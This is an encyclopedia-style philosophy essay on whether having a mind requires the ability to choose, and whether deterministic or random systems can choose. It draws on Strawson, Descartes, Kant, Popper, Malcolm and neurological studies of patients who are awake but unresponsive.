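# Free will and mind: whether a mind requires choice, and whether deterministic or random systems can choose

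## The questions and the terms they use

Free will is the ability to choose one's actions, with the kind of control that makes them up to oneself. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about whether humans have it. Most of the dispute concerns causes. If earlier events and the laws of nature settle what a person will do, it is hard to see what is left for the person to decide, and the same problem seems to arise if chance settles it. A less discussed part of the dispute concerns the mind. People ordinarily assume that anything able to think or feel can also choose. If they are right, any reason to doubt that something can choose is also a reason to doubt that it can think or feel.

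Three questions tend to run together here:

- Does a mind require choice, or could something think or feel without ever choosing?
- Can a system choose if fixed laws, chance or a mixture of the two drive everything it does?
- What do the answers imply about human beings, who have minds and also seem to be physical systems?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who thinks a chess program really chooses its moves but feels nothing believes that a rule-driven system can choose, but does not thereby take a view on whether a creature that feels must be able to choose. Computers are often the test case because nobody disputes that they follow fixed rules, sometimes with a random number generator added. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, discussed computers and free will in a 1951 radio talk.

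### Mind

The word "mind" has two senses, and a being can have a mind in one sense without having one in the other. A being has a mind in the *experiential sense* if there is something it is like to be that being, such as how pain feels or food tastes to it. A being has a mind in the *intentional sense* if it has states that are about things, as the belief that a train is late is about the train. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", which is different from doing something on purpose. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines the two main kinds of intentional states, beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent what things are like, and desires represent a state of affairs to bring about or rank several of them.

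In *Mental Reality*, the philosopher Galen Strawson defines a being as a mental being if and only if it is an experiencing being. Sleepers and people under anaesthetic would fail that test, so Strawson widens it to include any being that currently has all the equipment experience requires, whatever that equipment is. The line is meant to be sharp, because any experience counts, however faint, just as any number above zero is positive, however small. We may never find out where the line runs among amoebas, grubs and insects, but Strawson thinks it runs somewhere. On this view, a thing without experience has no mental properties, however clever its behaviour.

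The rival view starts from abilities. Strawson explains it with a series of machines that sort circles from squares. The simplest has no circuitry, just a round hole and a square hole sized so that each shape drops only through its own. A more elaborate one detects the shapes with a light sensor. Further along is an imaginary creature with blindsight, a condition in which people respond correctly to things they report not seeing. The creature sorts by sight but has no visual experience. All of them can do what we do when we sort shapes, and in our own case we call that a mental ability. On this view, an ability that is mental in us is mental wherever it occurs, so things without experience have mental properties, and having a mental property is enough for being a mental being.

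One can reverse this argument and say that the machines obviously are not mental beings, so the ability was never properly a mental one. Or one can say that playing chess is a mental ability in a person and a non-mental one in a computer, which sounds natural but treats a single property as two. Strawson finds none of the replies fully satisfactory and concludes that there is often no single right way to apply "mental" to abilities. Strawson therefore defines the mental being first and leaves the abilities for later, acknowledging that this expounds an intuition and is not an argument.

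The box with two holes seems to refute the crudest version of the rival view, since nobody wants to say the box has a mind. A better version has to specify which abilities count. The intentional sense is one way to do that, and it excludes the box because nothing inside it represents circles. Strawson's definition rules out by definition that a being could have a mind if it reasons and plans without feeling anything, but people disagree about whether it could, so both senses are needed.

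### Agency, choice and free will

Agency, in the useful sense, is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely being moved or changed. A much looser sense would count even acid as an agent, because it acts on metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception on which agency is the capacity to act intentionally, usually for a reason. The conception also covers whatever else one does by acting intentionally, so if you turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is also something you did. This conception may be too demanding, because simple organisms appear to act without having beliefs or desires. Randolph Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, calls cows and spiders agents but is unsure whether anything is ever up to a spider.

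Choice is the selection of one option from several by the chooser itself. A river that divides around an island, for example, does not choose a channel. The definition is easy to accept because it leaves "option" and "itself" undefined. An option might have to be something that could really happen given everything that has happened so far, or it might be enough that the chooser would have done it if it had wanted to. A selection might be made by the chooser itself as long as its own beliefs and desires produced the selection, even if they have causes going back before its birth, or the chooser might have to be the source in some stronger way. Courses of action that are all open to an agent at the time of choice are called *alternative possibilities*, and the meaning of "open" is part of the same dispute.

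Free will adds control to choice. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has selected one of two options, but the choice may not have been free. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2005) defined free will as a particular sort of capacity, in rational agents, to choose among alternatives, and added, "Which sort is the free will sort is what all the fuss is about." The current version (2002, revised 2022) describes free will as a significant kind of control over one's actions. It reports wide agreement among early modern philosophers that this control has two aspects, the freedom to do otherwise and the power of self-determination. These aspects correspond closely to the two open words in the definition of choice.

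### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. Clarke gives a precise version using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Our world is deterministic if every possible world that has our laws and is exactly like ours at one moment is exactly like ours at every moment. For example, if a second universe with our laws matched this one exactly at noon today, it would also match it in the years 1200 and 3000. The definition applies to the past as well as the future, and it does not mention causes.

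The definition of determinism refers to the whole world because what happens in one part can depend on something from outside it. *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a woman called Mary who stays outside a little longer because a bright blue star has caught her eye. The starlight entered the solar system only a day or so before, so a full description of the solar system a month earlier would have left it out and would not have fixed what Mary did. Determinism is also different from fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. In a deterministic world, what people do helps bring about the future.

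Indeterminism, the denial of determinism, is the view that the same past and the same laws allow more than one future. It would be true even if the only undetermined event were one particle popping into existence without cause every thousand years, though our worries about choice would then be the same as before. We don't yet know whether our own world is deterministic. Many physicists have thought that quantum mechanics rules determinism out, but one version of the theory, Bohmian mechanics, reproduces the apparent randomness from deterministic laws.

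### Undetermined, random, pseudo-random and unpredictable

Arguments about choice often go wrong by using "undetermined", "random", "pseudo-random" and "unpredictable" interchangeably. For any two of these terms, something can fit one but not the other. An event is *undetermined* if the past and the laws left it open. A sequence of outcomes is *random*, in the mathematical sense, if it has no pattern, so that no description of it is much shorter than the sequence itself. A *pseudo-random* sequence comes from a fixed rule but looks random to anyone who does not know the rule and its starting value, called the seed. Whether something is *unpredictable* depends on what somebody is in a position to know.

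**Undetermined and unpredictable.** Whether an outcome is determined is a separate question from whether anyone can predict it. On an idealised billiard table with no friction and a round obstacle in the middle, the laws of motion fix the ball's whole path from its starting position and direction. But each bounce off the obstacle magnifies small differences, so two shots that begin almost identically soon follow very different paths. Such systems are called chaotic. No one who measures the start with finite precision can predict the ball's path for long, even though it is fully determined. An outcome can also be undetermined but easy to predict. If a lamp has a 999 in 1,000 chance of turning green, and the past fixes only that chance, the outcome is undetermined, but anyone who bets on green will nearly always win.

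**Undetermined and random.** If the tosses of a fair coin are undetermined, the coin can still land heads more than 700 times in 1,000. That is very unlikely, but the resulting sequence would not be random, because its lopsidedness allows a shorter description. For the opposite case, a random sequence produced by a deterministic process, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* uses the "baker's transformation". It starts with a point in a square with sides of length 1. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts off the right half and stacks it on top of the left. The point's horizontal position *x* becomes 2*x*, or 2*x* − 1 if the point was in the right half. In binary, *x* is 0.*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃…, and a first digit of 0 means that the point is in the left half. Each step deletes the first digit and moves the others up one place, so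 recording which half the point is in before each step gives the digits of its starting position in order. For almost every starting position, those digits are as patternless as the tosses of a fair coin, although the rule determines every step.

Paul Humphreys proved in *Is "Physical Randomness" Just Indeterminism in Disguise?* (1978) that a deterministic system can produce random outputs even for someone who has complete information about its state, so such randomness doesn't only reflect ignorance of the exact starting point.

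**Random and pseudo-random.** Writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another without gaps (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), gives the sequence 011011100… In the long run, every block of digits appears as often as it would in a sequence of fair coin tosses. But the sequence is not random, because one line of instructions can regenerate all of it. The rules behind practical generators are much harder to detect. A widely used one, the Mersenne Twister, repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps.

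**Pseudo-random and undetermined.** A pseudo-random number generator follows a rule that fixes every output once the seed is given. Programs often take the seed from the computer's clock. If the time when someone starts the program is a matter of chance, so is the sequence that appears, but every number in it is determined from then on.

Whether a **pseudo-random** sequence is **unpredictable** depends on what the observer knows. Someone who has the rule and the seed that generate it can predict each number with certainty, but to someone without them it looks like noise.

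**Random and unpredictable.** A process can be unpredictable to us without being random. Suppose a machine gives quite different results from two starting positions a hair's width apart, but the same result from positions a thousandth of that distance apart. If our instruments can measure only to a hair's width, we cannot predict what it will do. But a short program given the finer measurement could write out everything the machine will do, so its behaviour is not random.

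"Chance", in the strict sense, means an objective probability that a process will have a certain outcome. This is not the same as being undetermined. The physicist and philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there for ever, but they also allow it to start sliding at any moment and in any direction, and they give no probabilities for when. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. If it is, the ball's slide is undetermined but has no chance in the strict sense.

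### Compatibilism, libertarianism and scepticism

*Compatibilism* is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist need not believe in determinism. *Incompatibilism* is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true.

*Libertarianism* is the incompatibilist view that free will exists and requires indeterminism. It has no connection with the political doctrine of the same name.

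*Free will scepticism* is the view that humans lack free will whether or not determinism is true. Strawson is a sceptic about ultimate moral responsibility. In *Free will* (2011), he also says that the experience of choosing convinces many people that they are absolutely responsible, and that no argument weakens this conviction.

In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Free will*, the results page for this question, 1,758 answered it:

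| Position | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.16% |
| Libertarianism | 18.83% |
| No free will | 11.21% |
| Agnostic or undecided | 4.55% |

Most of the others chose a combination of views or an alternative, or found the question too unclear to answer. Opinion has been fairly stable. In PhilPapers' comparison with its 2009 survey, support for compatibilism rose from about 59% to about 63%. The question was about free will, however, and philosophers who agree on that can still disagree about whether a mind needs choice.

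### The four claims

The three questions meet in a set of four claims:

1. Whatever has a mind can choose.
2. Nothing whose behaviour is wholly the product of prior causes and chance can choose.
3. Human behaviour is wholly the product of prior causes and chance.
4. Humans have minds.

There is some reason to accept each claim. Claim (1) is attractive because thinking seems to involve doing things, such as turning to a problem or dropping it. The thought behind (2) is that neither a falling stone nor a rolled die chooses its outcome, and it is not obvious how combining the two kinds of process would produce choice. Claim (3) seems to be what we should expect if people are made of the same matter as everything else, and it does not depend on whether physics turns out to be deterministic. Hardly anyone denies (4).

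They cannot all be true:

- By (4) and (1), humans can choose.
- By (3) and (2), humans cannot choose.
- These contradict each other, so at least one of the four claims is false.

The claims contradict each other only if "choose" has the same sense in (1) and (2), and "mind" has the same sense in (1) and (4). Humans have minds in both senses, so (4) is true either way. Claim (1) is less secure because it could mean that whatever has experiences can choose, or that whatever has beliefs and desires can choose, and one of these could be true while the other is false.

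## Whether there can be a mind that never chooses

Only a being that has a mind but cannot choose would refute the claim that whatever has a mind can choose. A being that never chooses is not enough, because it may still be able to. A being that cannot move is not enough either if it can still choose what to think about. Most of the cases that philosophers and neurologists discuss have one of these two weaknesses.

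### The Weather Watchers

In chapter 9 of *Mental Reality*, Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, a species rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They see clouds, believe that rain is coming, hope for sun and feel pleased or disappointed by the weather that comes. But they have no muscles or other means of moving, and their mental lives have no observable effects. They also have no dispositions to behave, unlike a paralysed person, who is still disposed to do things but cannot do them.

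Strawson argues against the theory that desires are dispositions to act, which is the most widely held view according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). On this theory, to want a mango is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to get you one, even if you never go to the shop. If the theory is right, the Weather Watchers want nothing, and Strawson has described something impossible.

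Some ordinary desires seem hard for this theory to explain. People can want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in their favour whatever they do. A defender can say that these are mere wishes. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, answers with the example of a man whose friend has written a paper about a strange substance on a distant planet. The man has no interest in the substance, but he badly wants his friend to be right, so he wants the substance to be what his friend says it is. He can do nothing to make this true, yet his desire is not half-hearted.

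The defender can also argue that a Weather Watcher that wants sun may count as disposed to act if it would act given a body and the belief that acting would help. Strawson replies, as Milligan explains, that the conditions that trigger a thing's dispositions cannot include turning it into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if someone assembled it into an opera lover. At most, the Weather Watchers are disposed to acquire a disposition to act. Michael Smith, who defends the action-based theory, treated this distinction as a quibble. Milligan thinks we need something like it to judge people's characters. We don't conclude that Gandhi was disposed to murder just because he would have tried to kill people if he had come to think it desirable.

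The comparison with the chemicals is a little unfair to Smith, because the heap has no mental states, whereas a Weather Watcher already has an attitude that would guide its behavior if it had a body. But this difference seems to help Strawson more than Smith. If the attitude already exists and explains what the creature would do with a body, it is hard to see how the attitude could consist in a disposition to do it.

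The claim that a Weather Watcher has beliefs is easier to defend. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) treats a belief as a set of dispositions to feel and think as well as to behave. A Weather Watcher that believes rain is coming would lack only the behavioural dispositions, since it could still be disposed to feel surprise at a clear sky and to infer that the ground will soon be wet.

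Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that wanting does not require a disposition to act, but disputes his view that it is tied to pleasure. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", which have no disposition to act and no capacity for pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note whether the weather meets them, which Roughley thinks is the core of wanting. They would still need to be able to believe things, since wanting something to be so requires some idea of what it is for things to be so. But setting a standard sounds like something one does, so these creatures may still be performing mental actions.

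As a counterexample, the original Weather Watchers have the same problem. Milligan points out that the action Strawson separates from desire is overt, public behaviour, and that mental arithmetic is a different kind of action. Nothing in the story prevents a Weather Watcher from turning its attention from today's clouds to last winter's storms. In *Luck Swallows Everything*, Strawson himself describes the compatibilist view that a completely paralysed person is still free to choose what to think about. If the Weather Watchers are possible, a mind does not need behaviour, but it may still need choice.

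A mind without choice would need the connections between its own mental events to be blocked. McGinn, in *Consciousness, Paralysis, and Functionalism*, describes "mental paralysis". A pain normally leads to other mental events, such as a desire to escape it or a decision to be more careful. McGinn argues that if a disaster in the brain blocked all of these effects, you would still feel the pain, because its effects come after it. He uses the case against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Functionalists can reply that a pain is a state that *typically* has such effects. But the case also suggests a being whose experiences, from birth, never lead to other mental events. It would feel things and could do nothing about them, even in thought. McGinn's argument gives some reason to think such a being is possible, though it is easier to accept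 for a moment's pain than for a whole life.

### Patients who follow commands without moving

Some people with severe brain injuries are in a position rather like the Weather Watchers'. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been in a traffic accident five months earlier. She was in a vegetative state, which means that she had periods of waking and sleeping but gave no sign of awareness. The researchers scanned her with fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity rose in an area involved in planning movement when they asked her to imagine playing tennis, and in areas involved in finding one's way around when they asked her to imagine walking through her home. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

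Critics suggested the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted about 30 seconds, until they told her to rest. In healthy volunteers, a sentence that merely mentioned tennis had no such lasting effect. In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti and colleagues found five patients out of 54 who could do these tasks. They asked one of them to imagine tennis for "yes" and his home for "no", or the reverse. He answered five of six questions about his life correctly and gave no clear response to the sixth.

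*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports on a much larger group of 353 adults at six centres. Staff gave each patient a standard bedside examination. Within a week of this examination, researchers asked the patient to do tasks such as imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, while recording brain activity with fMRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp) or both. The bedside examiners did not know the results of the recordings.

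| Response to commands at the bedside | Patients | Responded on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Some | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Slightly more than half of the 60 had already shown other signs of consciousness at the bedside, such as following something with their eyes, so the recordings were not the first evidence of a mind in those patients. The proportion who passed the test varied from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different patients. Failing is weak evidence that a patient is unconscious, since more than 60% of the patients who could follow commands at the bedside failed. A pass is stronger evidence of consciousness, because Bodien and colleagues used strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives and because a patient is unlikely to keep up a mental task for minutes by accident.

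These patients show that a mind can survive without outward behaviour, but not that it can survive without choice, because the test detects choice or something very close to it. To pass, a patient has to understand an instruction, remember it, start imagining at the right time and stop when told. Someone who felt pain and heard voices but could not direct their own thoughts would fail, and so would someone who felt nothing. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow commands in this way from others whose brains respond to speech without evidence of conscious processing. Some of the second group might have experiences but no ability to choose, and no test of this kind could establish whether they do.

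### Awake without a will

Akinetic mutism is a harder case. People with this condition are awake, and may follow a visitor with their eyes, but they hardly move or speak though they are not paralysed. One cause is damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain involved in motivation. In 1983, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who fell into this state after a stroke and had largely recovered a month later. She said she had been able to follow conversations but had felt no "will" to reply. She recalled having "nothing to say" and her mind being "empty". The biologist Francis Crick concluded in *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994) that she had lost her will, and suggested that the will might be located in or near the anterior cingulate.

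Taken at face value, her report describes a mind that had experiences and had stopped choosing. There are several reasons to be careful with it:

- She gave the report afterwards, from memory. A person who made no choices and a person who made a few and forgot them might say the same thing. Hugh Cairns and colleagues, who named the condition in 1941, described a girl who recovered when they drained a cyst in her brain, but who remembered nothing of the time before.
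- She was not completely inactive. While she was ill she nodded in reply to some questions and could slowly repeat sentences.
- Having nothing to say is an ordinary reason for keeping quiet. She may have lost the motive to speak and kept the ability to choose to.

The neurologist C. Miller Fisher found some support for this last possibility. He noticed that certain patients with abulia, a milder loss of initiative, hardly answered a doctor at the bedside but talked when someone telephoned them. Those patients, at least, still had the ability but needed the right prompt. The woman's report is decent evidence that experience can continue when someone wants almost nothing, but much weaker evidence that it can continue when someone cannot choose, which is what a counterexample needs.

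### Thoughts that happen to us

Perhaps ordinary thinking involves less choice than it seems to. Strawson argued in a 2003 paper that most of our thinking is something that happens to us rather than something we do. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) sets out and criticises this view. According to Strawson, we can set our minds to a problem, concentrate, or clear our heads to let ideas in, and then we wait. If you wonder what to have for dinner, you can direct your attention to the question, but the thought "I'll have pasta" simply arrives. Strawson thinks the same is true of judgements, creative ideas and even decisions.

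Strawson appeals partly to what thinking feels like to him. He also argues that the product of a train of thought is not an action, because we do not intentionally control what it will be. Seli replies that, on its most plausible reading, this argument assumes that an action requires *direct* control, meaning that we bring it about without doing anything else first. Seli considers this standard too strict. Turning on a light would not count as an action, because one does it by moving a finger. Seli also argues that we lack direct control over the acts of will and concentration that Strawson does count as actions, so applying the standard consistently would leave us with no mental actions.

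Seli suspects that Strawson's beliefs about mental action have changed how he experiences thinking. There is some evidence that beliefs can do this. When people press a button that makes a sound, they tend to perceive the two events as closer together in time than they were, and psychologists often use this effect as an indirect measure of the feeling of control. In 2014, Margaret Lynn and colleagues found that the effect was weaker in people who had just read essays arguing against free will. But that experiment concerned bodily actions. Seli's suspicion also applies to Strawson's opponents, who may feel that they produce their own thoughts because they believe that they do.

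Strawson thinks we can direct our attention, so on his view human minds still make choices. A decision may also be a choice without being an action. If my own beliefs and desires produce the thought "I'll have pasta", some compatibilists would say I have selected it myself, however it felt. But Strawson's view suggests what a mind without choice might be like. Even Seli agrees that sensations, worries, urges and stray thoughts typically feel passive. A being that had only these would have a mental life like a long daydream. It is hard to find a contradiction in that, although it is less clear that such a being could follow a long argument.

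### Experience that does nothing

T. H. Huxley thought that experience has no effect on behaviour. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata* (1874), he described experiments on frogs with the front part of the brain removed. Such a frog sits still if undisturbed, but it swims when thrown into water, and it climbs to keep its balance when the hand it is sitting on slowly turns over. Huxley inferred that the nervous system can produce well-adapted behaviour without consciousness. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine powers but which does nothing to drive the engine. On this view, now called epiphenomenalism, a brain state causes the action, and the feeling of deciding accompanies that state without causing anything itself.

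Huxley applied this to humans as well and called us "conscious automata", but he added that we have free will in the only sense he found intelligible, because we can often do as we like. The whole animal still selects one course of action from several. Huxley's view would only imply that our minds never choose if the chooser were the conscious part alone and the rest of the brain were outside it.

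The frogs are also weak evidence for epiphenomenalism. At most they show that some behaviour can happen without consciousness, not that consciousness has no effect when it is present. William James raised another problem for epiphenomenalism in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Pleasant experiences tend to go with things that are good for us, and unpleasant ones with things that harm us. Natural selection could explain this if feelings affect what we do. If they do not, being burnt could just as well have felt pleasant, as long as the brain still pulled the hand away.

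### Theories that tie the mind to activity

Enactive theories assume that having a mind is a form of activity. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and Thompson developed it in *Mind in Life* (2007). A living cell must continually rebuild itself from materials in its surroundings to go on existing, so some things are good for it and others bad. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is treating the sugar as food, and sugar is food only for something with that kind of metabolism. Enactivists see this as the most basic form of mind, or at least as what more complex minds develop from.

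Some enactivists go further and claim that seeing depends on a practical grasp of how things look different as one moves. They often cite an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except during daily sessions. In each session, one kitten walked around while its harness pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens in the baskets later failed to put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and did not avoid an apparent drop. They recovered after a few days of moving freely. But they may have seen normally all along and not learned to guide their legs by sight.

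If either form of enactivism is right, some imaginary minds are impossible, such as one in a system that does nothing to maintain itself. But an oak tree rebuilds itself without choosing anything in the relevant sense. The Weather Watchers could meet the requirement just by being alive, although the stronger claim about perception would count against their being able to see. Enactivism would support the claim that every mind can choose only if the activity a mind needs included selecting between options, or if the bacterium's swimming counted as a choice.

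Giulio Tononi and colleagues draw a tighter connection in *Only What Exists Can Cause* (2022). They rely on integrated information theory, according to which a system is conscious to the extent that it has causal power over itself as a whole, beyond the power of its parts taken separately. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Only what exists in its own right can really cause anything.
2. What exists in its own right is a system whose causal power over itself is at a maximum, and such a system is conscious.
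3. When a person makes a conscious decision, the system that exists in this sense is the person's consciousness, and the separate neurons are not.
4. So the person, and not the neurons, causes the action.

On this view, consciousness and free will depend on the same causal powers, so consciousness that causes nothing, like Huxley's steam whistle, is impossible. The argument depends heavily on its first two steps, which are claims about what it is to exist. Many neuroscientists and philosophers reject them. Someone could accept that a decision involves a whole network of neurons and still say that the individual neurons are real and do all the causing.

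Even if the argument works, it gives stronger support to the claim that choosing requires consciousness than to the claim that consciousness brings the ability to choose. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that integrated information theory implies that a large enough grid of very simple connected parts would be conscious, even if it did nothing interesting. He meant this as an objection, but Tononi accepted it. Under the theory, such a grid would have intrinsic causal power and experience, but apparently no alternatives to consider. The theory therefore seems to allow a mind that cannot choose.

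### Separating consciousness from free will

List takes the more common view that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. To show that it isn't necessary, he argues from the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions as we do but experiences nothing. It could have goals, options and control over its actions, which is all that free will requires on his account. He argues that consciousness isn't sufficient because a passive "experience machine" could have experiences without choosing or controlling anything. He accepts that the two usually go together in humans and other complex animals, but he thinks this could have been otherwise.

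This separation depends partly on how List defines his terms. He uses "thin" definitions, which assume as little as possible, and says that a necessary connection would return if acting on beliefs and desires required consciousness. Strawson thinks it does, because he holds that nothing can be a desire *for* anything without consciousness. If he is right, choosing requires experience, and the zombie wants nothing and so chooses nothing. But it would not follow that experience requires choosing, so the passive experiencer would still count against the claim that every mind can choose.

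The claim that a mind requires choice looks doubtful if having a mind means having experiences. A being that feels pain and can do nothing about it, even in thought, seems coherent, although nobody has found a clear real-life example and existing tests could hardly detect one. If such a being is possible, the fact that humans have experiences does not prove that they can choose.

Whether a mind in the intentional sense can exist without choosing depends on what it takes to have beliefs. A Weather Watcher does not need a body to believe that rain is coming, but it might need to be able to check the belief against what it sees and give it up if the sky clears. If such revision could simply happen to it, as Strawson thinks most thinking happens to us, it could have beliefs and desires without ever choosing. But if a thinker can revise a belief for a reason only by doing so freely, Weather Watchers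 do make choices.

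## Whether reasoning requires freedom

A being that only has experiences may not need to choose anything. A thinker seems different because it weighs evidence and changes its mind, and many philosophers have thought that only a free being could do this. If they are right, every mind that can reason can also choose, even if other minds cannot. Some of them also argue that nobody could have good reasons to believe in determinism, because people whose beliefs were fixed by the past would not hold them for reasons.

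### Judging as something we do

In the Fourth Meditation of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641, translated 2004), Descartes tries to explain why a God who does not deceive us lets us make mistakes. He argues that judging takes two faculties. The intellect only presents ideas, such as the idea that mind and body are the same thing, and the will then affirms the idea, denies it or withholds judgment. Because our will is unlimited while our understanding is limited, we can affirm things we do not understand. He concludes that we misuse our freedom when we go wrong.

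Descartes did not think a thinker must be able to judge either way. Once he noticed that he was asking whether anything existed, he could not help judging that he did. He considered this judgement free because nothing outside him forced it. In his view, the more strongly clear reasons incline us to one side, the freer we are, and having no reason to prefer either side is the lowest kind of freedom. In *Cartesian Autonomy*, Cottingham finds two seemingly incompatible accounts of freedom in Descartes's text. On one of them, a properly working will automatically accepts whatever the thinker clearly sees to be true. A thinker who understood everything would then never be undecided, and Descartes would call that thinker wholly free.

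In the third chapter of *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785, translated 2005), Kant argues that reason must regard itself as the author of its principles, because we cannot conceive of a reason that knowingly takes direction from outside about how to judge. For example, if I learned that a drug alone had made me think my train was late, I would stop treating the thought as my own judgement. Kant concludes that a rational being can act only "under the idea of freedom".

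Kant was nevertheless a determinist about the world as it appears to us. Pereboom (2026) explains in *Kant on Free Will* that Kant thought someone who knew enough about a person's character and circumstances could predict the person's every action with certainty. But Kant denied that an action could be free if such causes fully explained it. He held that we can also think of ourselves as we are in ourselves, apart from the order of natural causes, though we can know nothing more about ourselves considered in this way.

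### The self-refutation argument

Epicurus, writing around 300 BC, argued that people who think everything happens by necessity cannot criticise anyone who disagrees, because on their own view the disagreement also happens by necessity. He did not explain why a statement made by necessity could not also be well supported. J. R. Lucas offered a reason in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970): if determinism were true, a determinist's arguments would be conditioned reflexes and not really arguments. Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen describe the idea common to many such arguments, which is that asserting determinism would itself be a determined effect, like every other human act. The argument can be set out like this:

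1. If determinism is true, earlier events caused the determinist's belief in determinism.
2. If earlier events caused a belief, the believer does not hold it for good reasons.
3. Nobody can rationally assert something that they do not believe for good reasons.
4. So if determinism is true, the determinist cannot rationally assert it.

The argument concludes that if determinism is true, no one is justified in believing it, which leaves open whether it is true. Simon-Pierre Chevarie-Cossette illustrates this in *Free Will and Epistemology*, a 2019 special issue of the *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy*. He imagines a student who comes to believe that he will not acquire a single justified belief that day. The student may be right, but if he is, he has no justification for thinking so.

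Determinists more or less have to accept (1). One could question (3), since people rightly report what they see without giving reasons, but nobody can simply see that determinism is true. So the argument depends mostly on (2).

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane defended something like (2) in 1932, arguing that if chemical processes in his brain produced his opinions, the laws of chemistry, not the laws of logic, determined them. He retracted the argument in 1954. Karl Popper, in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, gives the counterexample of a computer, which obeys the laws of physics and can also work in full accordance with the laws of logic. Similarly, a pocket calculator's circuits cause it to show 56 for 7 × 8, and that answer is correct.

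Calculators don't have beliefs, but (2) also fails for ordinary beliefs. Suppose a woman sees rain and comes to believe that it is raining. Seeing the rain caused her belief and is also a good reason for it. If it had played no part in producing the belief, it would not be her reason for holding it. Elizabeth Anscombe argued against C. S. Lewis in 1948 that we distrust beliefs that come from prejudice or a brain tumour because such causes tend to produce false beliefs, which gives us no ground for distrusting every belief that has a cause.

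**Grasping a reason.** Defenders of the argument answer that a system can produce reliable output without grasping a reason. The calculator would have shown 54 if someone had wired it differently, and it does not understand that 56 is right. Popper, who accepted that Haldane's version failed, developed his own reply in a dialogue. One speaker points out that computers follow logic because human minds designed them to. The other replies that natural selection and schooling have shaped brains in much the same way. The first then asks what standard a computer fails to meet when it makes a logical mistake. He argues that other computers and logic books cannot be the standard, because they may also contain mistakes, so there must be abstract, non-physical standards of validity. Popper concludes that materialism may be true but cannot be supported by rational argument.

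Even if Popper is right about the standards, this does not help to show that reasoning requires freedom. A determined brain could meet an abstract standard, just as the calculator meets the standards of arithmetic.

Whether grasping a reason requires freedom depends on what grasping a reason is. Part of it seems to be ability, such as being able to use the same step in a new case or to drop a conclusion when a premise turns out to be false. Determinism does not rule out such abilities. Another part may be the experience of seeing that something follows. The calculator presumably lacks that experience, but this is a lack of consciousness and does not yet show a need for freedom. Anyone who holds that reasoning requires freedom has to name something else that reasoning needs and that a determined thinker could not have. Indeterminism alone does not look promising, because someone who fully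 understood a proof but might still not accept its conclusion would seem less responsive to reasons than someone who was bound to accept it.

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm (1968) reached a similar conclusion by considering intentions. He imagined a complete theory of the nervous system that explained every movement of the human body not due to outside forces, without mentioning what anyone wanted. Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to get it. Malcolm argued that if the state of the man's nerves was enough to produce each movement, he would have climbed in the same way without wanting the hat, so wanting it does not explain why he climbed. The same would hold for everything anyone did, so Malcolm concluded that if such a theory were true, nobody would ever do anything intentionally.

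This creates two paradoxes. Asserting something is an intentional act, so anyone who asserted the theory would be a counterexample to it. And if nobody says anything for a reason, nobody can assert the theory on rational grounds. Malcolm compared this with the statement "I am unconscious", which I cannot truly assert, though someone else can truly say it about me. Nobody, however, could truly assert the theory. He accepted that these paradoxes do not show the theory to be false.

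The weak point in Malcolm's argument is its claim that the man would have climbed even without wanting the hat. If the desire is a brain state, or depends on one, then without it his brain would have been different and he might have stayed on the ground. Malcolm thought it meaningless to identify an intention with a brain state, partly because he saw no way to locate an intention in the brain. But he admitted in a postscript that he was not entirely convinced the two explanations were incompatible. His argument also has little to do with determinism in particular. A theory that gave only the probability of each movement would leave out the man's desire too, so randomness in the brain would not restore it.

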